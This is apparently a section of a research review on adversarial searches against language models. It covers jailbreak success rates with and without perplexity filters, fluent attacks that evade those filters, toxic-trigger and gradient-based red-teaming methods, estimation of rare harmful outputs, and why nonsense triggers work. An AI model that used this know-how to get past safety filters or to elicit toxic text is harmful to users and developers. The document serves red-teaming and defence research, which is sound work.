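Recent evaluations mostly use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an aligned model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several kinds of jailbreak succeeded with and without a perplexity filter.

| Attack | Kind of text | Vicuna, no filter | Vicuna, filter | Qwen 2.5, no filter | Qwen 2.5, filter |
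|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Nonsense suffix | 80% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Random search | Written prompt with a searched suffix | 89% | 88% | 85% | 71% |
| PAIR | Fluent prompt by a language model | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Fluent prompt by a language model | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The filter nearly eliminated GCG's successes and had no effect on the fluent attacks. The random-search attack also uses a searched string, but it mostly survived, probably because the written prompt around the string lowers the average perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, found the same weakness on a larger set of fluent attacks. Its perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 attempts, including 346 successful jailbreaks, at any of five thresholds. The audit concludes that the detector still works against the nonsense it was built to catch.

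Attackers can also search for strings with lower perplexity. When Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss, its 20-token strings succeeded in 32% of cases and passed the windowed filter in 17%. Ten-token strings succeeded in 52% and passed in 32%. This matters for toxic triggers, which can be even shorter; the GPT-2 trigger had six tokens. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that an automated attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 inputs.

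He and Glass limited perplexity in their searches for plausible inputs, so a filter with the same limit would have passed every trigger those searches found, including triggers for 10.2% of the malicious targets on the Ubuntu model. Long, unrestricted gibberish is therefore easy to block, but not everything that a gradient-guided search can find is. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without a filter.

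### Attackers who send nonsense on purpose

A string that ordinary users rarely type still matters if an attacker can choose to type it. Perez and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker needs only one successful input, while the developer has to defend against all of them. Jain and colleagues add that people don't normally check the inputs to a language model, so attackers gain little by making them look natural.

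An input may harm someone other than the person who types it. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The attacker may not even need access to the chat window. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* deals with attacks hidden in material that an assistant retrieves, such as emails.

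Nonsense inputs are worth testing, but how much blocking them protects a model depends on the attacker's other options. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 without a filter, PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for GCG, which produces nonsense strings. An attacker whose nonsense strings were blocked could switch to readable prompts. Blocking the strings would help more on a model that withstands readable prompts.

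### The combined probability of the failing strings

Someone typing random tokens would practically never hit a particular nonsense string that triggers toxic text, but there may be a vast number of such strings. If one in a billion of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token strings made GPT-2 write racist text, there would be 1.6 × 10¹⁹ of them, and random typing would hit one about once in a billion tries. The risk depends on this total, which a search that finds a single string doesn't reveal.

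Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate such totals. They choose a distribution of inputs and a target token, and ask how often an input drawn from that distribution makes the model pick the target under greedy decoding. They tested their methods on tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

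Their most successful methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that favours failures and then corrects for the bias. If p(x) is the probability of an input in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the second one, then

probability of failure = average over x drawn from q of (p(x) / q(x)) × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the model produces the target and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose half the inputs drawn from q cause the failure, and each of these is 50 million times as likely under q as under p. The estimate is 0.5 / 50,000,000, or one in 100 million.

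One version adapts GCG to draw the inputs. It picks a random position in the string and uses the gradient to propose a token that should raise the target's score, favoring tokens that are common in the original distribution. It then accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit each string in proportion to q. This turns a gradient-guided token search into a way to estimate risk, and it worked better than a simpler gradient method on the larger of the models tested.

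The ratio p(x)/q(x) also shows how much a failing string contributes to the total. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training on the inputs found. The weighting would address part of the complaint about nonsense, because a string that is very unlikely in the chosen distribution would count for very little. The training loop in He and Glass has no such weighting.

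The search can still miss every failing input, and the estimate is then zero even though the true probability is not. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened frequently for the rarest tokens. Their method searches over the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, so it doesn't need to find an actual string. It breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased than those of an earlier activation method, which tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, but they varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that a developer mainly worried about underestimating a catastrophic risk may prefer the earlier method.

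Both studies used models with at most four layers, single-token outputs and inputs made by drawing each token independently, such as strings of random English words. Their numbers don't apply to a chatbot that insults real users. But the studies show that researchers can measure the total probability of failing strings, at least in small models, so neither side has to guess it.

### Rare failures at the scale of deployment

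Even a heavily used chatbot is very unlikely to receive a particular nonsense string by accident. Suppose the chance of a prompt being exactly a given six-token trigger is 10⁻²⁰, which is far higher than the chance of typing it at random. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would then receive it by accident about once in 270 million years. Heavy use matters much more for rare failures on ordinary questions, since a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply would produce about 1,000 such replies per billion questions.

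Ethan Perez later worked on this problem with Jones and colleagues, who made forecasts by extrapolating from the riskiest questions in a small test. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability falls roughly as a power of the number of questions. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. The predicted highest probability would therefore be about 0.2% among 10,000 questions and 1.7% among 100,000.

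Across all sizes of the tests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those of a simpler statistical model were too low in 72%. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they missed replies that gave the same information in other words.

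In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a given question. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct the result by importance sampling. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing replies from the original model, and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

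They also drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them across 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These failures occur without any nonsense string, but many are so rare that a normal test with one reply per request would miss them.

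The wording of a request also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have judged the request almost perfectly safe. This strongly supports searching over inputs, provided the search covers sentences people might actually write.

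## The view that the search should return natural text

In Angell and colleagues' test, another model reworded the requests without any information about which changes would make the reply worse. A gradient provides that information, so supporters of the third view want to keep it and restrict the search to text that a user might write.

*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ordinary user could type a fluent trigger by accident. It adds that gibberish triggers don't work against a voice assistant, because speech recognition only passes on normal language. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that fluent prompts are harder to filter and make better negative training examples.

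There is no formula for whether a person might write something, so each method relies on a substitute.

### Adding a language-model score

The simplest substitute is a second term in the loss. In their searches for plausible inputs, He and Glass minimised

L(x) = −(1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − (1/n) Σₜ log p_LM(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The first term is He and Glass's usual loss for a toxic reply y. The second is low when a separate language model assigns the input x a high probability. They started each search from a sentence sampled from that language model. They switched the second term off whenever the input was as probable as ordinary test sentences, so that the search then optimized only for the reply.

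The resulting triggers were much more grammatical, but some were still strange. One "plausible" trigger for the Switchboard model begins with the word "i" five times in a row. The language model had learned from telephone transcripts, in which people stumble over their words. Its score therefore measures how closely text resembles the training data, which may differ from what users type.

ARCA's perplexity term works similarly, except that the audited model scores its own prompt. Jones and colleagues also fixed the prompt's opening words, which makes that part fluent and lets the auditor choose a subject. The search still fills in the remaining tokens, and many of the published prompts read like fragments of headlines. Jones and colleagues expect that scoring with a better language model would produce more natural prompts.

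The attack loss and the perplexity term need comparable scales. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which adds GPT-2's perplexity to the 2019 trigger search for classifiers, reports perplexities of up to 100,000 and classifier losses of at most 5. If the raw numbers were added, the perplexity would far outweigh the classifier loss, so the method rescales it. He and Glass avoid the problem by using logarithms, because the natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5. The gradient remains useful under such constraints. In one test with limits on perplexity and parts of speech, the gradient-guided search cut the classifier's accuracy to 12%, compared with 27% for a random search.

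However, adding a fluency term doesn't always help. *ADAPT* compared GCG prompts made with and without a fluency term, and found no significant difference in how interpretable people judged them. This may be because GCG changes one token at a time. Most single-word changes to a grammatical sentence make it ungrammatical, so a search that penalises bad grammar can get stuck before it reaches a better sentence. *ADAPT* applies its higher fluency penalties only in later iterations.

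### Searching the input of a text generator

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, use a generator that turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into a short phrase that serves as the trigger. Their search changes the noise instead of swapping words in the trigger.

Song and colleagues put the generated phrase in front of a batch of texts, run the classifier and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the noise. A method similar to the Gumbel-softmax trick carries the gradient through the generator's word choices. The generator produces poor text when the noise is unlike the noise used in training, so after each step the search moves the noise back to within a fixed distance of its starting point. They ran 256 searches and chose the trigger with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low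 GPT-2 loss.

Song and colleagues' natural triggers were somewhat weaker than those from Wallace and colleagues' older search. On positive film reviews, an eight-word natural trigger cut accuracy from 89% to 27%, while a trigger from the older search cut it to 16%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 83% to 9% with the natural trigger and to 3% with the older one. In paired comparisons, raters found Song and colleagues' trigger more natural 78% of the time and the older one 11% of the time. When raters saw single texts with the trigger attached, they judged 44% of Song and colleagues' texts natural, compared with 23% for the older attack and 83% for real text.

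Natural triggers raise a new problem because their meaning can change the correct answer. In another test, the classifier judged whether a second sentence followed from a first. Adding a phrase about women taking a photograph before the second sentence reduced accuracy to 0% on pairs where that sentence had originally followed. But a sentence that opens with an unsupported claim may no longer follow, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem in fact-checking. Its strongest trigger cut a classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to 0.014, but also reversed the meaning of the claims. Effective triggers were harder to find when they had to preserve that meaning.

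### One searched token in a written sentence

Mehrabi and colleagues limit the search to one token and let a dialogue model write the rest. They tested this on DialoGPT, a small chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, by having one copy attack another. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations, half on neutral topics and half on more sensitive ones, with the attack in the third turn.

The universal trigger search first produces a collection of single tokens. The attacking copy receives tokens from this collection, along with the conversation so far, and writes ten candidate messages. Toxicity classifiers score them, and in the strongest version the attacker sends the most toxic one.

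These messages had an average perplexity of about 160 under GPT-2. Six-token triggers averaged about 10 million without a language-model term in the search and 10,000 with one, while normal DialoGPT conversation scored about 39. Human raters, who scored fluency from 1 to 3, mostly gave the messages a 2 or 3 and rated the unconstrained triggers very poorly. By the raters' count, these messages and both kinds of trigger each drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time.

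However, much of their effect comes from the attacker's own toxicity. When the attacker sent the most toxic of the ten candidates, Perspective API gave its messages an average score of 0.61 and the replies 0.21. When it sent the least toxic candidate, its messages averaged 0.10 and the replies 0.11.

Mehrabi and colleagues propose a defence that first checks the chatbot's reply with a toxicity classifier. If the reply is toxic, one explanation method identifies the word most responsible for that classification, and another finds the word in the user's message that led to it. The chatbot masks the user's word and writes a new reply, repeating the process if necessary.

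This eliminated all toxic replies as measured by the defence's own classifier, as expected, because the defence repeats until that classifier detects no toxicity. Masking a single word was enough for every attack except the six-token search with the language-model term, where it worked in about 90% of cases. Changing the subject was equally effective, but raters found the masked replies more relevant. In a separate test on 100,000 prompts for GPT-2, one round of masking reduced toxic outputs by 81% as measured by the defence's classifier, but by only 31% with Perspective API and 23% with a third classifier.

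Masking only the token found by the search would have prevented 75% of the toxic replies to the most toxic messages, but none of the toxic replies to the least toxic messages. The words that DialoGPT added around the token therefore caused many of the toxic replies. This makes the attack more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the gradient contributed.

### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

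All these searches for toxic text need examples of it or a word list. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, use a safety classifier instead and run the gradient all the way from its verdict back to the prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Set up a table of token probabilities for six prompt positions, as in GBDA. At first all tokens are equally likely.
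2. Use the Gumbel-softmax trick to draw a soft prompt, with a blend of tokens at each position.
3. Feed the soft prompt to the language model and let it write four soft tokens. The same trick turns each prediction into a blend, which goes back into the model before the next step.
4. Give the soft prompt and the soft reply to the classifier, which outputs the probability that the reply is safe.
5. Run a backward pass through the classifier and the language model, and adjust the table to lower that probability.

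The weights of both models stay fixed. At the end, the method takes the most probable token in each row, so the finished prompt consists of real tokens.

The classifier scores the prompt and reply together so that it can detect, for example, when the model agrees with something racist. As a result, the search found prompts so offensive that the classifier rated the exchange unsafe even when the reply was harmless or meaningless. In the response-only variant, the classifier therefore receives "Hi" in place of the prompt, so the search can succeed only by changing the reply.

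Another variant adds a realism loss:

−Σᵢ Σᵥ πᵢ(v) log p_LM(v | earlier prompt tokens)

Here πᵢ(v) is the table's probability for token v at position i. The loss is low when the table assigns high probability to tokens that are likely to come next according to a pretrained language model. The loss's weight rose from 0 to 1.9 during the search. Wichers and colleagues also trained a language model to write the prompts, using the same gradient to update that model's parameters.

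The researchers tested each method with 200 prompts on a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. They also rebuilt Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method for comparison. A larger classifier, with 8 billion parameters, judged the final replies, and repeated prompts counted only once. Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts from each method on a scale of 1 to 5.

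| Method | Unsafe, judged on the reply | Unsafe, judged on prompt and reply | Prompt coherence | Prompt toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12% | 33% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Realism loss | 62% | 86% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Response-only | 57% | 42% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Trained prompt writer | 19% | 20% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The plain method mostly fooled the classifier used in its search, which rated 71% of the exchanges unsafe. The larger classifier rated 33% unsafe when given the same information and 12% when given only the reply. The larger classifier rated the response-only variant's replies unsafe more often than the variant's own classifier did. But Perspective API flagged only 21% of them, probably because LaMDA's safety classifier treats opinions about political parties as unsafe and many of these replies concerned politics or religion. The search worked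 better with longer texts. With nine prompt tokens and six reply tokens, the larger classifier rated 85% of the replies unsafe, and Perspective API flagged 84%.

German was another shortcut for the search, because LaMDA's classifier was less reliable in that language. Half the prompts from the realism variant were initially German. When the researchers removed German tokens from the vocabulary, the variant's success rate rose from 44% to the 62% in the table.

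The 12% success rate for reinforcement learning understates how often its prompts worked, because many were duplicates. Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 prompts raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24. The prompts are coherent, but all ten published examples ask the model for an unsafe or offensive word. The researchers had instructed the prompt writer to think of ways to make a language model say something unsafe. When they replaced this instruction with "Hi", the success rate fell to zero.

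Wichers and colleagues also used DPO to train a safer LaMDA. With the plain method, 20% of prompts still drew a reply judged unsafe from this model, compared with 3% for response-only and 0% for reinforcement learning. They did not try the realism loss on this model. However, they counted any reply containing triple parentheses, an antisemitic marker, as unsafe. In seven of the ten published examples, the reply merely repeats or closes parentheses from the prompt, so the 20% figure probably overstates how much hateful text the safer model wrote.

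### How probable the prompts are

The prompts from the plain method have a mean log perplexity of 11.18 per token under the pretrained language model. If this is a natural logarithm, the probability of a typical six-token prompt is

e^(−6 × 11.18) = e^(−67.1) ≈ 7 × 10⁻³⁰

or roughly 10⁻²⁹. For reinforcement learning the mean is 4.77, which gives e^(−28.6), or about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The realism loss brings the mean down to 7.94 and the probability up to about 2 × 10⁻²¹. That makes a prompt some 300 million times as likely as one from the plain method, but still far less likely than one from reinforcement learning.

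The plain method's prompts are extremely odd. Their log perplexity is higher than 10.8, which is what a model would score by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability. The ranking by log perplexity also seems meaningful, since human ratings of coherence give the same order for the five methods.

But these figures are the probabilities that a language model would write the exact prompt, not that a user would. If users typed text with these probabilities, a chatbot that received a billion prompts a day would receive a particular reinforcement-learning prompt about once every seven years. People surely ask chatbots for rude words far more often than that. The figures also leave out other wordings of the same request.

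Selecting for low perplexity can favour a model's style over a person's. When Hardy and colleagues scored text with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own continuations had a mean log perplexity of 3.07, compared with 4.28 for prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot. Minimising perplexity would therefore steer a search away from some of the things people type.

### Prompts that are already toxic

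The realism loss made prompts more coherent and also more toxic, raising their average Perspective API score from 0.73 to 0.89. Most of the published examples combine slurs with ordinary connecting words, and LaMDA often continues with similar text. Mehrabi and colleagues likewise found that adding a language-model term to the universal trigger search made the triggers more toxic.

A likely reason is that language models continue text with more of the same kind, so many inputs that are both fairly probable and likely to lead to abuse will already be abusive. A search that rewards both properties without penalizing toxic prompts will tend to find these abusive inputs.

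In some of these failures, then, the model may have been going along with the prompt. A chatbot should not do that, but this is less surprising than an insult in reply to a polite question, and a developer could find it by typing abuse into the chat window. The 62% therefore doesn't mean that LaMDA often gave toxic replies to polite users.

Toxic words can lead to toxic output without forming a sentence. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) found that prompts from a standard test collection led to toxic output 0.6% of the time. The rate was 2.3% for five words picked at random from the worst of those prompts, and 3.0% for five words picked from those that an explanation method identified as responsible for the toxic output. With only 100 new prompts of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

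ARCA's score for harmless prompts addresses the problem directly. The response-only variant helps indirectly, because a toxic prompt no longer affects its classifier's score. Raters gave its prompts a toxicity of only 1.9, but the prompts were also the least coherent. Wichers and colleagues did not test whether combining the response-only classifier with the realism loss would let their method find prompts that are both readable and harmless.

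### Fluent searches without the target's gradients

Recent methods for finding fluent prompts that elicit toxic text mostly do without the target model's gradients. Hardy and colleagues train an attacking language model by preference training. Its reward for a prompt x and a reply y, after a conversation s, is

α × unsafe(y) + ζ × unsafe(x, y) + γ × log p(x | s) / length(x)

A safety classifier supplies the first two scores. The third is the prompt's average log-probability per token under the target model. The attacker starts from harmless Reddit conversations and has three turns to steer them towards unsafe text.

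With γ at 0.25, 39% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best rival method and 2.6% for an untrained attacker. The mean log perplexity of the prompts was 3.67, only 0.6 above the untrained attacker's. Lower values of γ produced more unsafe replies but odder prompts. The target was a base model that had not been trained to refuse, so these rates don't apply to an aligned chatbot. The attacker also earns reward when its own words make the exchange unsafe, and many of its prompts, though fluent, contain stereotypes or sexual content.

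*How Toxic Can You Get?* presents EvoTox, which rewrites a question in five ways, sends each version to the target model and keeps the one whose reply scores as most toxic. It repeats this for ten rounds. Human raters found the evolved questions only slightly less fluent than the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, expert raters gave replies to the original questions an average toxicity of 1.6 and replies to the evolved ones 4.5. The targets included DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *ToxSearch* (2025) keeps a diverse population of prompts instead of evolving a single one.

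EvoTox starts from potentially harmful questions, and four of its five rewriting instructions ask for homophobic, insulting, racist or sexist replies. The racist and homophobic rewrites won most often. The results show that readable text can draw toxic replies from aligned models, but the questions are not typical of what people ask.

These methods weaken the case for keeping the gradient because they find fluent prompts without white-box access. The gradient doesn't necessarily save time either. Wichers and colleagues needed three to five minutes per prompt, so generating 200 prompts one at a time would take 10 to 17 hours. Their reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, though on a larger machine, and could then generate prompts quickly. The gradient's main advantage in their tests was variety, since the realism variant found many more distinct prompts that worked.

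Natural prompts can also lead to false positives from the toxicity classifier. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated tester prompted Llama 2 with a question about how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. The model's polite reply was that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

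## Why the strings work

Developers can often guess why a fluent prompt drew a bad reply, but a nonsense string is harder to explain. It may exploit something general that the model learned from its training text, such as a link between a word and a subject. If so, it can help developers find other inputs that would fail, and training against it may be worthwhile. Or the string may work because of an accident of the weights, in which case it doesn't help predict which other inputs would fail. A search tests hundreds or thousands of strings and keeps whatever lowers the loss, so we should expect it to find both kinds of string.

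### Triggers that match patterns in the data

The best evidence for learned patterns comes from classifiers. The "nobody" trigger attacks models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Earlier researchers had found that some words in the second sentence give the label away. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

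PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent. If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs with a certain word are, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. To keep rare words from getting extreme scores, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to the counts.

"Nobody" had a higher PMI with contradiction than any other word in the dataset, and all ten listed contradiction triggers ranked above the 97th percentile. Three words chosen by PMI alone, without a search, each cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89% to below 4%. This result is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that triggers can be predicted from the data.

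The same search mostly failed to make classifiers predict "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers link entailment to words that the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't match the words in every pair. If so, the failures, like the successes, result from patterns the classifiers learned.

Word associations explain much less in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking a phrase from a paragraph. Here the researchers put a fixed false answer in the trigger, and the search chose the words around it. Some of those words make sense, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word just before the answers to "why" questions. Others, such as "how", never occur in that position. The table gives the share of questions for which the model picked the false answer.

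| Question | False answer alone | Best of 20 strings built from high-PMI words | Searched trigger | Searched trigger, words shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0% | 31.6% | 1.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% |

The high-PMI words did little better than the false answer alone, except on "who" questions. Word order was crucial for "why" questions but mattered less for "who" and "where".

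The model also evidently chose phrases that seemed to be the right type of answer, which explains more of the triggers' success. Each trigger supplied such a phrase, and when Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 96% of "why" questions and on all the others. But part of each trigger seems to suit only the model it was made for. Deleting a token always weakened the trigger on that model, yet deleting some tokens from the "why" trigger raised its success on a different model from 50% to 73%.

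### Associations behind toxic text

He and Glass traced one death threat to its likely origin. Their technical-support model gave the threat a high probability after a roughly grammatical sentence about not knowing how to kill something. "Kill" is common in the Ubuntu chats the model was trained on, where killing a process means stopping a program. The chats also contain jokes in which someone will "kill you" for a mistake. He and Glass think the model generalised well from these but never learned that "kill you" needs a joking context.

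This trigger exploits an association the model learned from harmless text. Removing all text about killing processes from the training data would make a technical-support model much less useful, so even an informative string may not help a developer find text that should be removed.

He and Glass's comparison of datasets also fits the learned-pattern reading. On Ubuntu, perplexity on the replies is 62 for a language model that doesn't see the user's sentence and 51 for the attention model, which does. On Switchboard, the figures are 42 and 41. The Ubuntu model also had far more minimum hits on malicious targets. He and Glass believe that a model is easier to manipulate through its input if it has learned a stronger link between input and reply, but with so few datasets, the evidence is only suggestive.

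Heidenreich and Williams provide broader evidence on GPT-2, covering four subjects: vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the shape of the Earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject, they wrote supporting, opposing and mixed sets of target sentences. They used 50 triggers per set, drew 20 samples with each trigger, and labelled the samples by hand.

| Subject | On-topic samples, average trigger (supporting / mixed / opposing targets) | On-topic samples, best trigger |
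|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 88% / 83% / 85% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Climate change | 85% / 86% / 73% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17% / 50% / 39% | 50% / 95% / 90% |
| Flat Earth | 17% / 19% / 6% | 75% / 70% / 55% |

The triggers controlled the subject of the text much better than its stance. Vaccine triggers tended to produce text against vaccines, and climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change, even when the target sentences took the other side. Opposing targets weakened these tendencies but didn't reverse them. The trigger seems to set the subject, while GPT-2's training text seems to largely determine the stance. On the two fringe subjects, the targets' stance did shift the output's stance, but Heidenreich and Williams had too few on-topic samples to conclude much.

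Heidenreich and Williams also counted the tokens in the flat-Earth triggers. The 40 most frequent include symbols and meaningless fragments, but also "Hitler", "WTC" and "Illuminati", which come up in conspiracy theories but have nothing to do with the Earth's shape. One failed trigger contained pieces of words about relativity, and GPT-2 responded with text about gravity and Einstein, so the recognisable words still influenced its output. The researchers can't explain the symbols and fragments, and they leave open why triggers exist.

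In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) analyzed the 2019 trigger that made GPT-2 write racist text. Deleting its words from left to right made racist output steadily rarer. Only six of the 24 possible orders of its four words produced coherent racist text, and five of those six ended with the name of the racial group. Replacing that name with a nationality still gave offensive output, but when they replaced it with random English words, only five of 100 gave problematic text. Since the name by itself rarely leads to racist output, the effect seems to need both a group at the end and the nonsense before it. The evidence is thin because they tested only one trigger and took ten samples for each deletion.

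Subhash and colleagues propose that a trigger works like a summary of its target text in the model's internal space. For each sentence, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors, then projected the averages into fewer dimensions. The trigger for racist text lay near its target sentences and other racist text, and further from positive sentences about the same groups. Triggers for vaccine and flat-Earth text lay near sentences on both sides of the argument, which matches their weak control over stance. However, the final layer holds the information GPT-2 uses to predict the next token, so texts that lead to similar continuations should be close together there. The clustering therefore mostly confirms that the trigger works.

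### Eliciting harmless sentences with gibberish

Making a model write an insult through search does not by itself show that the model leans towards insults. To check for such a leaning, Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, compared harmful sentences with ordinary text. They used GCG to look for 20-token strings that would make four chat models write exact target sentences. The 800 targets included 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a list of harmful sentences.

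The search made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 55% of the harmful sentences, 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email sentences. For Vicuna 7B, the figures were 81%, 66%, 40% and 35%. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the models' alignment doesn't extend to such odd inputs. Since the same search also produces many harmless sentences, its success on a harmful one is weak evidence that the model is especially prone to harmful text.

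The target's predictability seems to matter more. The harmful and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity and were the easiest to elicit, while strings of random tokens were elicited less than 3% of the time. He and Glass's random word sequences, which produced no hits, fit the same pattern. These searches can elicit much of what a model might plausibly write, whether or not it is toxic.

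The strings use knowledge from training. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although none of the target sentences did, and some strings for headlines contained "news" or "title". Naming a source apparently makes text in its style more likely. On average, only about two of a string's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful.

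The same strings are also very fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of them, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. But the model has to reproduce a whole sentence exactly to pass the test, so a small drop in one word's probability can be enough to fail. The fragility is therefore weaker evidence that the strings work by accident than it seems.

### Whether single tokens or the whole string carry the effect

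If a string works through learned associations, a few meaningful tokens should do most of the work. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested this with strings that imitate ordinary prompts. They took 100 prompts, sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna 7B, and used GCG to find a string that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the distance between the original prompt p* and the string p as

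d(p*, p) = average over replies y to p* of [log P(y | p*) − log P(y | p)]

The distance between two prompts is zero if the model gives every reply the same probability after either one. For a request to describe how stars form, a paraphrase by GPT-4 was 16.3 from the original and a garbled string was 4.4. If the distance uses natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 80 times less likely after the string than after the original request, but 12 million times less likely after the paraphrase. When the search started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, it improved on that guess in 92% of cases.

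Melamed and colleagues then replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the replies more for the nonsense strings than for ordinary prompts, although they had thought that many of the tokens might be safe to ignore. The importance of token order varied between model families. On the Pythia models, shuffling affected almost every ordinary prompt more than its paired nonsense string. On Mistral, it affected the nonsense string more in about three quarters of the pairs, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference.

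Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token strings that made a model continue with exactly the sentence it had written after a Wikipedia passage. On Pythia 6.9B, they could shorten 73% of the 208 strings without changing the continuation, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Nearly half of the tokens they deleted were digits, punctuation, bits of code or similar, compared with a quarter of those they kept. Some of the gibberish is probably padding, because the search has to produce ten tokens.

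They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, and others were keywords with only a few, usually close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the model's sentence. Such a sensible change is unlikely to be an accident of the weights.

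The last token mattered most, and replacing it with almost any other token ruined the result. Most token pairs inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data. But the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as pairs in normal text, so the model begins the continuation from a pair like those it was trained on. Token order mattered too. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the strings and used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the new continuation matched the original. The score was 0.03 when they shuffled the whole string and 0.06 when they kept the last token in place.

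The two teams' results on single tokens conflict less than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of many replies, which almost any edit will cause. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most probable continuation stayed the same. They also tried thousands of replacements, whereas Melamed and colleagues used a single odd marker.

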